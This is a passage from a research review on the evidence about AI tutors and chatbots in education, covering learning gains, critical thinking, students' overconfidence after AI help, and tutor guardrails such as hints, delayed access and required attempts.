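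A test of far transfer would remove those clues. For example, after several weeks of AI tutoring on linear equations, researchers could give students a business studies task about two phone contracts and see who thinks of writing an equation. They would need a comparison group that had spent the same time on equations without AI, because ordinary teaching also often fails to produce far transfer.

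AI help may work less well for far transfer than for ordinary exams, because the hard part of far transfer is noticing which idea applies. A student who pastes a problem into a chatbot usually leaves that decision to the chatbot. Even a tutor that withholds answers may make the decision for her if its first hint is to write an equation. A tutor could instead ask her what kind of problem she thinks it is, which would give her practice at deciding, but it's not known whether that practice would help her with the phone contracts.

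## Do AI tutors improve reasoning, argument and writing?

Most of the tests described so far had right and wrong answers, because researchers have mainly studied mathematics, programming and science. Schools also want students to think well about questions that have no answer key. Education researchers call this higher-order thinking, after the upper levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that starts with recalling facts. Saying when the Berlin Wall fell requires recall. Explaining how protests in East Germany and changes in Soviet policy each contributed to the fall requires analysis, which means working out how ideas are related. Judging which of the two mattered more, and giving reasons, requires evaluation.

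These studies test argument more often than any other form of higher-order thinking. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026) uses a common framework that divides an argument into a claim, evidence and reasoning. A student might claim that schools should start later, cite evidence that teenagers slept longer after one school changed its hours, and reason that better-rested pupils pay more attention.

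### Measuring thinking, or asking about it

Researchers can measure reasoning, argument and writing by having people score students' arguments against a list of criteria, or by giving a critical-thinking test, which might ask whether a conclusion follows from a passage. Many studies instead ask students whether the AI helped them think critically, which is easy to do but doesn't measure skill. A student may feel that she reflected deeply because a chatbot kept asking her questions, yet write the same argument she would have written without it.

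*Beyond Automation* (Degen and Asanov, 2025), a German experiment, compared two chatbots that 65 trainee teachers used to develop a research question. One was Socratic: it asked guiding questions so that students would work out the answer themselves. The other was an ordinary chatbot with no teaching instructions. Students who used the Socratic chatbot reported significantly more support for their critical, independent and reflective thinking than those who used the ordinary one.

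The study plan, Degen's *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), also called for experts to rate the research questions. *AI-mediated instructional guidance* (Degen, 2026) reports that the questions improved somewhat in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. With only about 30 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The students' opinions alone, however, would have suggested that the Socratic chatbot was better at teaching the skill.

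### Socratic chatbots in schools

The most encouraging result comes from *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* (Kao et al., 2025), a randomised trial with 90 tenth-graders at a Taiwanese high school. Two groups did argument-driven inquiry, in which students investigate a scientific question and argue for a conclusion. One of these groups received Socratic prompts and feedback from ChatGPT's Study Mode, and the other received feedback from classmates. A third group had no intervention.

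The ChatGPT group gained significantly more than both other groups in scientific argumentation and critical thinking, after adjusting for starting scores. The comparison with the group that received classmates' feedback is more informative, because both groups practised inquiry, so practice alone can't explain the difference. The ChatGPT group also reported more engagement and more confidence in their ability.

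The trial found no significant effect on metacognitive self-regulation, which means planning and checking one's own thinking. If there was really no effect, ChatGPT may have been doing the checking for the students. They would then have to learn to do it themselves before they could manage without the prompts. But with only about 30 students per group, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

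The trial's abstract also doesn't make clear whether students could use ChatGPT during the final assessments. If they could, some or all of the gains may reflect ChatGPT's help. Otherwise, the trial is good evidence of learning, though from a single school.

In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi (2025) studied 122 pupils aged 14 to 18 at schools in Brussels and Seville. In one part of the study, pupils did school exercises with either a Socratic chatbot or one that gave direct answers. Those with the Socratic chatbot interacted with it more but did not score significantly better on the tests, and a larger share of them found it less helpful.

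The two trials don't contradict each other, because Kao and colleagues compared a Socratic chatbot with no AI, while Blasco and Charisi compared one with another chatbot. The European pupils also had only one hour-long session. *When AI meets the classroom* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the European Commission's account of the European study, adds that pupils struggled to apply what they had learned to new contexts without the chatbot. All of them had used AI, so the study can't show whether they would have done better after an hour without AI.

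In the other part of the study, pupils guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing a chatbot's estimate. Those who also saw the chatbot's step-by-step reasoning guessed significantly more accurately. This result concerns assisted performance, and the explanation may simply have made pupils more willing to accept the estimate.

Some claims about Socratic chatbots aren't based on studies of students. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by Means of a Socratic Chatbot*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and Käser (2025) tested their chatbot on a simulated student. This is a reasonable way to debug a chatbot, but it is not evidence that people learn from it.

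### Researching a question with ChatGPT or Google

The evidence for harm comes mostly from people who used an ordinary chatbot to gather information or to write. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 German university students to advise a fictitious friend on whether sunscreen containing nanoparticles was safe. The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to use ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and 47 to use Google. After exactly 20 minutes of research, the students wrote a recommendation with reasons, without notes or access to the websites or chats.

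Two raters counted how many of seven relevant points each student made, for example that people might inhale nanoparticles from a spray, or that the particles are a risk only when the skin is damaged. The ChatGPT group averaged 1.20 points and the Google group 1.87, a gap of about 0.7 SD. The two groups made similar recommendations, and both favoured the sunscreen more often than they opposed it.

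Stadler and colleagues describe this as lower-quality reasoning, but the score measures how many considerations students remembered, which is only part of a good argument. A student who listed four points without connecting them scored 4, while one who explained a single point carefully scored 1.

The ChatGPT group also reported less mental effort. The largest difference was in a measure meant to capture effort spent making sense of the material, which they rated at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 in the Google group. Stadler and colleagues suggest that Google users remembered more because they had to find and connect the information themselves. The effort ratings fit that explanation, but the example question for this measure is whether it was hard to connect the main ideas, so it may have measured difficulty as much as useful effort. The ChatGPT users may also have finished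 early and spent the rest of the 20 minutes idle.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports similar results from a much larger set of seven experiments, with 10,462 participants in total. The results support the idea that people develop shallower knowledge from an LLM's summary than from searching the web, even when the core facts are the same, because the summary spares them the work of finding and combining sources. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025), one of the researchers, describes the temptation to "get a polished synthesis and move on". Part of the evidence from the experiments is participants' own reports of how much they had learned, which have the same weakness as the ratings in Germany.

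This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces the student's work. Yet the Middlebury students with ChatGPT learned slightly more than those with only web search. This may be because they could combine ChatGPT with web search, whereas Stadler and colleagues gave each student only one tool.

### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of AI and thinking, and one of the weakest. It assigned 54 people from universities around Boston to three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with Google and one with no tools. Each person wrote three 20-minute essays, in separate sessions, on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak.

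Participants wore a cap of electrodes that recorded small voltage changes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). From these recordings, the researchers calculated connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes were statistically linked. They reported that connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools, weaker in those using Google and weakest in those using ChatGPT.

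Brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone thinks. Kosmyna told Scientific American (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, 2025) that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can indicate deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or being overwhelmed. People who have ChatGPT write part of an essay are also doing a different task from people who write all of it, so a difference in brain activity is to be expected.

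The researchers also asked participants to quote from essays they had finished minutes earlier. According to Walker and colleagues, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group (83%) couldn't do so, compared with two of 18 (11%) in each of the other groups. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but it mostly shows that people don't remember sentences they didn't write. People who can't quote an essay, even one they wrote themselves, may still understand the topic and be able to explain the argument.

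In a fourth session, the ChatGPT users wrote without tools and the people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. The claim that ChatGPT leaves a "cognitive debt" comes from this session, because the former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than people who had worked unaided from the start. However, only 18 people took part, and they all wrote about a topic they had already covered. The neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American that this may draw on different mental resources from writing about a new topic. Connectivity also rose in the people who switched to ChatGPT, which he called the opposite of what one might expect.

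Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, make several more serious criticisms:

- By their calculation, the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data and didn't explain clearly how they corrected for this. Without a correction, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives at the usual 5% threshold, even if the groups didn't differ at all.
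- A "significant connection" in the study is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections doesn't show how strong a group's connectivity was overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group came out ahead of the group without tools.
- The preprint contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

They also note that the Google group could quote just as well as the group without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cognitive debt grows with the amount of outside help.

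Kosmyna's team doesn't appear to have published a formal reply. The project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had already described the study as preliminary and acknowledged its small sample, though it still says the ChatGPT group did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". Kosmyna was more careful in the interview, saying the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think long term. The quotation result is believable, but the study gives almost no evidence that ChatGPT weakens reasoning.

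### Feedback on students' own writing

AI can also comment on a student's own draft. The largest trial of this, by Ferman and colleagues, predates ChatGPT and covered about 19,000 pupils in 178 Brazilian public schools for a school year. Walker and colleagues report that automated feedback raised essay scores compared with no feedback, and that adding human graders didn't raise them further. This is good evidence that frequent automated comments can improve writing, but the software wasn't a conversational tutor and couldn't write essays for pupils.

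Trials with language models are smaller, and their results are less clear. In a 2026 trial by Meyer and colleagues, which is also included in Walker and colleagues' review, 391 German students got comments on their English essays from either teachers or GPT-4. The two groups did not differ significantly in their revisions or their later writing. That is encouraging for schools where teachers have no time to comment on drafts, but the trial can't show that either kind of feedback helped because every student got feedback. In a US economics course, teaching assistants who could use AI-suggested comments gave more feedback. Their students produced better revisions, perhaps only because they followed the comments, but didn't score significantly higher on a later test.

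Two quasi-experiments by Schechter and colleagues used broader tests. In both, US sixth-graders used Coursemojo, a program that asks questions and gives feedback during ordinary reading and writing lessons. They scored about 8 points higher than comparison students on Tennessee's state English test and 10.5 points higher on Texas's. But the Coursemojo students in Texas did no better than the comparison group on a second standardised test, and other differences between the groups could explain some of the gains.

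These studies don't show that AI tutors improve reasoning in general, or that chatbots damage it. One meta-analysis reported a benefit for higher-order thinking, but its publisher has retracted it. There is fairly good evidence of a narrower harm: people who let a chatbot gather the information or write the text often remember less of it afterwards. The evidence of benefit is strongest for feedback on writing. The evidence that Socratic practice improves argument depends heavily on one trial of 90 students.

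In a convincing test, students would argue about an unfamiliar topic without help some weeks after the tutoring ended, and raters would score them without knowing who had used AI. The second Middlebury essay, which students wrote unaided, came fairly close, but it was on the same topic as the first.

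## Do students know how much they have learned?

The German trainee teachers who used a Socratic chatbot felt that it had helped them think, but their research questions were not detectably better than those of students with an ordinary chatbot. Misjudgements like this matter because students largely decide what to revise and when to stop. A student who wrongly believes she can divide fractions will move on, and may not discover her mistake until the exam.

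### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is the score a student predicts minus the score she gets. Suppose a student practises fractions with a chatbot, predicts that she will get 5 out of 6 on a test without it, and gets 3. Her error is +2 questions, or 33 percentage points, so she is overconfident. If she had predicted 2, her error would be −1 and she would be underconfident. Researchers can ask for the estimate before the test or straight after it, when the student has answered the questions and has more information to base it on.

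A class can have an average error of zero even when its students are poorly calibrated. If one student predicts 5 and gets 3, and another predicts 3 and gets 5, their errors cancel out although each was wrong by two questions.

A predicted total also doesn't show whether the student knows which of her answers are right. To find that out, researchers ask how confident she is in each answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose our student gives her three right answers 90, 80 and 60, and her three wrong answers 85, 50 and 40. Her average confidence is 67.5% and she got 50% right, so she is again overconfident. But her ratings partly distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Of the nine possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, she was more confident of the right answer in seven. Researchers call this proportion, 0.78, the area under the curve (AUC). A student who is more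 confident of every right answer than of any wrong one scores 1, and one whose ratings are unrelated to correctness scores about 0.5.

The two measures are independent. If the student had added 10 points to every rating, she would be more overconfident, but her AUC would still be 0.78. The AUC may matter more when she is deciding what to revise, because a student who overrates everything but knows which topics are her weakest will still revise those first.

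### Why help can feel like knowledge

People can't inspect their own knowledge directly, so they judge it by clues such as how easily an answer comes or how clear an explanation seems. A chatbot's clear explanation of how to divide 3/8 by 5/8 gives a student little evidence of whether she could have remembered the rule herself or known which fraction to turn upside down.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) links this to 2005 work by Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork on "illusions of competence", in which learners who have support while studying overestimate how well they will do without it.

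Correct answers can also mislead students about how much they have learned. If a student solves four homework problems and a chatbot solves the other six, all ten get a tick. Without the chatbot, she might have got six wrong and realised that she needed more practice. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally make people check their understanding, and suggests that novices are especially affected.

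A student can make two separate mistakes, overrating the work she does with AI and overrating what she could do without it. She is probably right to expect 9 out of 10 for homework done with an accurate chatbot, but she may be badly wrong to expect the same mark in an exam without the chatbot because the homework went well.

### Overrating work done with AI

The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from work done with AI help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 adults in the United States answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. They had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) next to each question and had to send it at least one message before answering. On average, they got 13.0 questions right but estimated 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT probably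 helped.

The item-by-item confidence ratings were not much more accurate. Average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and the average AUC was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

Participants also overrated ChatGPT, estimating afterwards that it would have got 17.7 questions right on its own. When the researchers ran it alone 100 times, it averaged 13.7. Participants overrated it by about as much as they overrated themselves, which suggests that much of their overconfidence was misplaced trust in the AI. If so, the size of the error depends on the model, and an estimate of 16.5 could easily have been too low with a chatbot that got 19 out of 20 right.

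People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a weak correlation of 0.21). Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern of overestimation in a second study of 452 people, which included a group without AI. They paid participants for accurate estimates, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

In the first study, participants also guessed how many questions they would get right without AI. Their average guess was 11.6 before they began, and it was still 11.6 after about 40 minutes with ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT didn't change their opinion of their own ability, even though they greatly overrated what they had achieved with it. They didn't then answer the questions alone, so we don't know how accurate the guess was. The earlier group's score of 9.5 suggests that it was too high, but people often overrate themselves even when they haven't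 used AI.

### Judging what one can do alone

In the Turkish high-school trial, Bastani and colleagues asked students after each unassisted exam to rate how much they had learned from the session and how well they had done in the exam. Students with GPT Base, the nearly unguarded version of GPT-4, had lower exam marks than the control group, but neither of their ratings was significantly different from the control group's. Students with GPT Tutor, the guarded version, did no better in the exam than the control group but rated their performance significantly higher. They also found the practice more useful.

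Bastani and colleagues have weaker evidence than it seems for calling the students' perceptions "overly optimistic". They didn't ask students to estimate their marks, so they could compare only the average opinions of each group. Students rated their exam performance on a scale from "Excellent" through "Average" to "Very Poorly". Everyone in a GPT Base student's class had used it too, so a student who compared herself with her classmates could correctly have called her performance average even if the whole class had done worse.

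That can't explain why students with GPT Tutor rated themselves higher. But the difference was small, and it is less certain than the significance test implies, because the analysis of these ratings treated students as independent although the researchers had assigned whole classes. The GPT Base group's ratings are also too imprecise to show that students didn't notice they had learned less. Their perceived learning could have dropped by about as much as their exam marks did.

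Students in both AI groups were willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the control group was, about two minutes more with GPT Base and nearly four more with GPT Tutor. This isn't overconfidence, because both programs had raised their practice marks and help during the exam would probably have been worth a few minutes.

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) compared what pupils thought of a study method with what they remembered later. The main analysis covers 344 pupils aged 14 or 15 from seven schools in England. They studied two short history texts, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. All of them studied one text with a chatbot running GPT-3.5. For the other, some took notes without AI, and the rest had both the chatbot and a notepad. The researchers suggested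 ways to use each method but didn't tell pupils about the test, which came three days later.

| Average test score | Chatbot | Notes | Chatbot | Chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 184 | same 184 | 160 | same 160 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Remembering facts (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Notes alone beat the chatbot on all three measures, by about 0.4 SD for comprehension and for facts. Adding notes to the chatbot helped much less, and not at all with free recall. Pupils spent about a minute longer on the text when they took notes, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results. No group only read the texts, so the chatbot may have helped a little, but less than notes did. The pupils also had more practice at taking notes than at using a chatbot. About half took notes often or always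 when reading for school, while about 15% used a chatbot as often.

Of the pupils who had tried both the chatbot and notes, 42% preferred the chatbot, 27% preferred notes, and the rest were undecided or indifferent. (This is a plurality, although the paper's abstract reports it as "most".) These pupils found the chatbot more enjoyable, less difficult and more helpful for understanding and learning the text. Of those who had tried the chatbot both with and without notes, half preferred the combination and only 16% preferred the chatbot alone. The most common reason for preferring it alone was that it did the work for them.

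A pupil can know that notes work better and still prefer the chatbot because notes are tedious, so a preference isn't a judgement of learning. The helpfulness rating is more relevant, but pupils gave it minutes after studying. The chatbot may have helped them understand a difficult sentence at the time, even if they remembered less three days later. When the researchers asked how well they had done on each task, pupils rated the two methods about the same. They missed the advantage of notes, but they didn't claim to have done better with the chatbot.

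### Managing one's own study

Judging one's own knowledge is only one part of self-regulation. Some researchers worry that AI makes students do less of the other parts too, and call this "metacognitive laziness". *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (Yizhou Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines how generative AI affects motivation, learning processes and performance. Maier and colleagues cite it for the claim that people who delegate mental work to an AI assistant can lose some control over their own learning.

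"Laziness" can mean two different things. A student who doesn't check an answer that is nearly always right may be saving time sensibly, and may still check well when she works alone. It would be more serious if months of AI use made her worse at checking even without it. Researchers who observe students only while they have the AI can't distinguish the two.

Trials that measured self-regulation have had mixed results. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week trials in high-school physics, with 387 students in total. In one, 121 students had to use a system that recommended work to them individually. Low-achieving students who received AI-generated hints improved their physics scores by 0.67 SD, but self-regulated learning fell by 0.48 SD among high achievers. Perhaps the compulsory system replaced study routines that already worked for the high achievers. Neither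 figure is precise, because dividing 121 students by achievement leaves small groups.

AI can also prompt students to regulate their own learning, for example by giving them individual feedback, as they work, on their thinking, their motivation and how they monitor their learning. Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026) tested this with school pupils in a randomised trial, *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*. Another approach, Socratic questioning, had no significant effect on self-regulation in the Taiwanese science trial, although students' arguments improved.

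*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* is more positive. It describes AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students in which the AI could not give answers, focused on strategy and reflection, and followed clear rules for passing problems on. The researchers conclude that AI can support self-regulation under these conditions, and think the design and setting may matter more than the model. They also call for longer follow-up, because students who plan well when a mentor prompts them may stop when the mentoring ends.

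### Telling people how they have used AI

If people hand too much work to AI because they don't notice how much learning they lose, telling them might help. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK, who did ten fraction practice problems online and saw the correct solution after each one. They then predicted their score on a six-question test and took it without AI. The test used new numbers but the same operations, so it measured near transfer.

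The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group had no AI, and the other four had an assistant that offered guidance first and gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked. Of those four, one had only the assistant, one also received feedback on how it used the assistant, one could also earn points for using the assistant less, and one had both the feedback and the points.

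After every practice problem, a language model read the person's conversation with the assistant and wrote short feedback in three parts: how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. Someone who had asked for the full solution might be told that they had practised reading a method instead of producing one, and asked what they could still do from a blank page the next day. The researchers instructed the model not to praise, criticise or recommend anything, to see what people would choose to do once they had the information.

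In the reward groups, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for part of the calculation, and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. Everyone else earned 10 points for any correct answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Asked for the complete answer | Test score | Predicted minus actual score (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
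| No AI | – | 65% | −0.93 |
| Assistant only | 18% of problems | 62% | −0.53 |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% | −0.60 |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 58% | −0.68 |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% | −0.55 |

People in the two feedback groups combined asked for the complete answer on about 5 percentage points fewer problems than people without feedback. They were just as likely to ask for one at some point, but after asking for one, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

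The feedback groups also scored 5.3 points higher on the test, but this result is less certain. The gain is statistically significant on the one-sided test that Maier and colleagues had planned (p = 0.03), but a conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 10.7 points. Even if the gain is real, it only brought people up to the level of those who had practised without AI.

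The reward had no significant effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores, but it made people use the assistant less overall. Asking for guidance did not reduce anyone's points, yet people who could earn points seemed to ask for somewhat less of it. That difference could be due to chance.

Participants in all five groups underestimated how they would do on the six-question test. The error was largest without AI, at nearly one question, and was about half a question with the assistant alone. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the assistant inflated people's confidence. Seeing the correct solution after every problem may have limited overconfidence, because people could tell when they had gone wrong. They also knew that they would take the test without help. A student doing homework with a chatbot may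 not see correct solutions or expect an unaided test.

The feedback also didn't make people better at judging themselves. Their predictions were no more accurate than other people's, and their confidence was no better a guide to which answers were right. They may have asked for fewer answers because they understood how asking for them hurt their practice. But they may also have felt watched, or guessed what the researchers hoped for despite the neutral wording. A group that read equally long notes about something else would have helped distinguish these explanations.

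Underconfidence may also be harmful. Before practice began, participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were of solving fraction problems without AI. For each additional point of confidence, the odds of asking for a complete answer on a given problem were about two-thirds lower. Some of the people who doubted themselves were right to, since they also did worse on the test, but others may have asked the AI to solve problems they could have solved themselves.

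## Which guardrails and design features protect learning?

Maier and colleagues let people ask for complete answers but tried to make them want fewer. Developers can also build limits into the tutor, such as making it give hints before answers, locking it until the student has read or tried something, or requiring several correct answers before the student moves on. Another option is to leave the tutor unchanged and change which problem the student gets next.

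To find out whether one of these features matters, researchers have to change that feature and nothing else in the lesson. Few have done so, and their results don't favour the strictest designs.

### Hints before answers

Hints before answers, as in the older cognitive tutors, are meant to make a student produce the next step herself instead of copying it.

*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this order with 199 US college students recruited online. The lesson was about the multimedia principle, the idea that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. Students did 13 tasks, eight of them multiple-choice, and could revise their answers after feedback from GPT-5, which drew on a teacher's slides.

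Half the students got layered feedback. If their first answer was wrong, GPT-5 encouraged them and gave a hint. If they were still wrong, it gave the correct answer and explained it. The other half got the answer and explanation straight after their first attempt.

The students who got the answer straight away learned more. On a test immediately after the lesson, they scored 11.24 out of 20 and the layered group scored 10.40, after adjustment for their scores beforehand, a gap of roughly 0.3 SD. Yet the layered group reported more mental effort and reported feeling more encouraged and more independent.

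Cao and colleagues partly attribute the gap between the groups to trial and error. Students with layered feedback submitted three or more answers on an average of 2.1 tasks, compared with 1.5 in the other group, and students who did this more often had lower test scores. But students who don't understand a topic will also need more attempts. In the researchers' analysis, the harm linked to repeated attempts was about as large as the benefit linked to feeling encouraged, so the two cancel out and leave the whole gap unexplained.

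A simpler explanation is that the layered group got fewer explanations. When students in that group answered correctly the first time, GPT-5 praised them and offered advice for further study, but didn't explain why the answer was right. The other group got an explanation even after a correct answer. Some of the correct multiple-choice answers must have been guesses, and students in the layered group weren't told why those guesses were right.

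### How this fits with the Turkish result

In the Turkish high-school trial, students whose chatbot gave answers freely did worse in the exam than those whose tutor gave only hints. Walker and colleagues contrast this result with Cao's and liken Cao's immediate answers to what a general-purpose chatbot would give. But Cao's students had to submit an attempt before they saw any answer, whereas the Turkish students could paste in a question before thinking about it. Both of Cao's groups therefore had a guardrail, and the experiment tested only what should happen after the first attempt.

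The Turkish hint-giving tutor and the unguarded chatbot also differed in the quality of their help, because only the tutor had correct solutions and teachers' notes on likely mistakes. In Cao's experiment, by contrast, both versions had the same slides and GPT-5 wrote all the feedback. Walker and colleagues suggest that adding a teaching structure may not be enough, and that the content of the guidance may also matter.

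The tasks also differed. The Turkish exam tested procedures, such as finding the equation of a line, which people need practice to carry out reliably. Cao's test was mostly about understanding a principle and recognising when someone had applied it well, which a clear explanation can teach. An answer with an explanation is a kind of worked example, and worked examples help beginners most because searching for a solution takes up attention they need for understanding it. The multimedia principle was probably new to most of Cao's participants, while the Turkish students were revising topics they had already covered.

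Cao's students took the same test immediately before and after the lesson, which favours those who had just read the right answers. The groups might rank differently a month later or on unfamiliar examples. The result is a good reason to doubt that more hints are always better, but it doesn't count against making students try first. It also shows that an ordinary explanation can help a lot. *Turning Errors into Successes* treats a good standard explanation after each attempt as the benchmark that help from a language model should beat, but many trials of AI tutors have no such comparison group.

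Some tutors instead ask the student to explain. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), 92 people practised calculus for an hour. One group only solved problems, another also chose explanations from a menu, and a third wrote explanations in their own words and got feedback on them from an LLM. The groups' test scores did not differ significantly. On problems that didn't contain enough information to solve, the third group's explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than the first group's, but the third group wasn't significantly better at choosing the right answer. They may have improved mainly at explaining, which they had practised. In Fütterer and colleagues' trial, German pupils learned about as much with standard ChatGPT as with prompts to use study strategies.

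### Making students wait

A developer can also lock the chatbot at first, so that students have to start on their own. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected this to help. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each right answer.

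Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, which chance could explain. The 0.21 SD difference between the two tutor groups is significant according to the paper's abstract, but the p-value is 0.066. The evidence that waiting did harm is therefore fairly weak, and there is no sign that it helped.

Students with free access still read for 5.7 minutes on average before sending their first message, and then asked more as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor opened and fewer after that. Fischer and colleagues think the wait made students save questions they could otherwise have cleared up as they read. This is plausible, but the waiting group also had the tutor for only 15 minutes instead of 25. A fourth group with the tutor for just the first 15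 minutes would have shown whether the order mattered or only the amount of time with the tutor.

The laboratory also removed most of the temptation to misuse the tutor. Students couldn't finish early or open other websites, they earned money for what they learned, and they had no exercises that the tutor could do for them. Even so, the tutor raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who didn't much mind being bored, and hardly at all among those who did. Fischer and colleagues treat such comparisons as only suggestive, because they split the sample in several ways. But restrictions on a tutor are plausibly least useful to students who would have restrained themselves anyway.

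### Letting a program decide when to unlock the chatbot

If every student has to wait ten minutes for a chatbot, one who gets stuck after two minutes waits as long as one who never needs help. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tried to fit the timing of access to the student. They had 105 university students in Spain read three short texts about social media and self-image. Each text came with three multiple-choice questions, and students had to get one right before they could see the next. One group could always use a chatbot and another never could. For the third group, a program decided when to unlock the chatbot for each text, if at all.

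The researchers trained this program by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn the most points. The program based its choice on the number of wrong attempts, the time the student had spent on the text, and whether she had used AI on earlier texts. It earned points when students finished the questions, when they got access to the chatbot after struggling, and when they alternated between working with and without AI. It lost points for slow progress and for unlocking the chatbot too early. Because this kind of training takes many attempts, the researchers used simulated students, whose behaviour they based on a pilot with nine people.

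After the reading, everyone did a group drawing activity, so that they couldn't rely on short-term memory, and then took a test without AI.

| Access to the chatbot | Students | Average requests | Test score (out of 8) | Answers correctly judged right or wrong (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 36 | 11.3 | 4.03 | 5.17 |
| Timed by the program | 37 | 2.5 | 5.11 | 5.95 |
| Never | 32 | 0 | 5.25 | 5.84 |

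Students with timed access to the chatbot scored 0.59 SD higher on the test than students with unrestricted access, and were also better calibrated. But they did no better than students who had no chatbot. In the timed group, 43% never used the chatbot, either because the program didn't unlock it or because they chose not to. The benefit may therefore have come from using less AI, with the timing adding little. Adding a group whose chatbot unlocked at random moments, for the same total time, would help test this.

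Rotter and colleagues conclude that timed access is better than both alternatives. They say it is better than having no chatbot because participants made fewer mistakes and worked slightly faster during the reading tasks, but neither difference was significant after they adjusted for the different mix of men and women in the groups. They also assigned everyone in a session to the same condition, and there were only nine sessions. One session of tired or distracted participants could have shifted a group's average, and the analysis doesn't account for this.

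Free access seems to have helped in Berlin and done harm in Spain. The most likely reason is that the students in Spain had questions that they could paste into the chatbot and had to answer correctly to move on. The experimenter had also strongly encouraged them to use it. The Berlin students only had to understand a text. If this is right, a lock is most useful when the chatbot can complete the assignment, and may hinder students who are reading to learn.

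### Requiring an attempt, or offering help unasked

A tutor can also withhold help until the student has attempted the task. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 graduate students in an online data-science course at the University of Michigan. The students compared a faulty program with a correct one, then wrote a hint to help the faulty program's author fix it without giving away the solution. One group worked alone. Another could click to see a hint written by GPT-4. A third had to write a hint first, then saw GPT-4's version and revised their own.

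Students who wrote first ended up with significantly better hints than those who worked alone. About 12.5% of their hints failed to identify any mistake in the program, compared with 25% in the group with AI on request and 45% in the group without AI. But they wrote these final hints with GPT-4's help, so this is assisted performance. After seeing GPT-4's hints, about 39% of these students also made changes that worsened their own hint in some way, for instance by giving away the solution. One student deleted a correct piece of advice, possibly because GPT-4 hadn't mentioned it.

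Learning is harder to judge. On a test at the end of the course, students who wrote first averaged 5.67 out of 10, those without AI 5.70, and those with AI on request 4.75. This is what one would expect if an early AI hint replaces thinking, but chance could also explain it. Singh and colleagues compared only 55 students, partly because a misprint in the syllabus led some to think the test was optional. The two hint-writing assignments were also a small part of the four-week course. The first took the write-first group a median of 28 minutes, compared with about 11 for the other groups, so if the write-first group did learn more, the extra time might be the reason.

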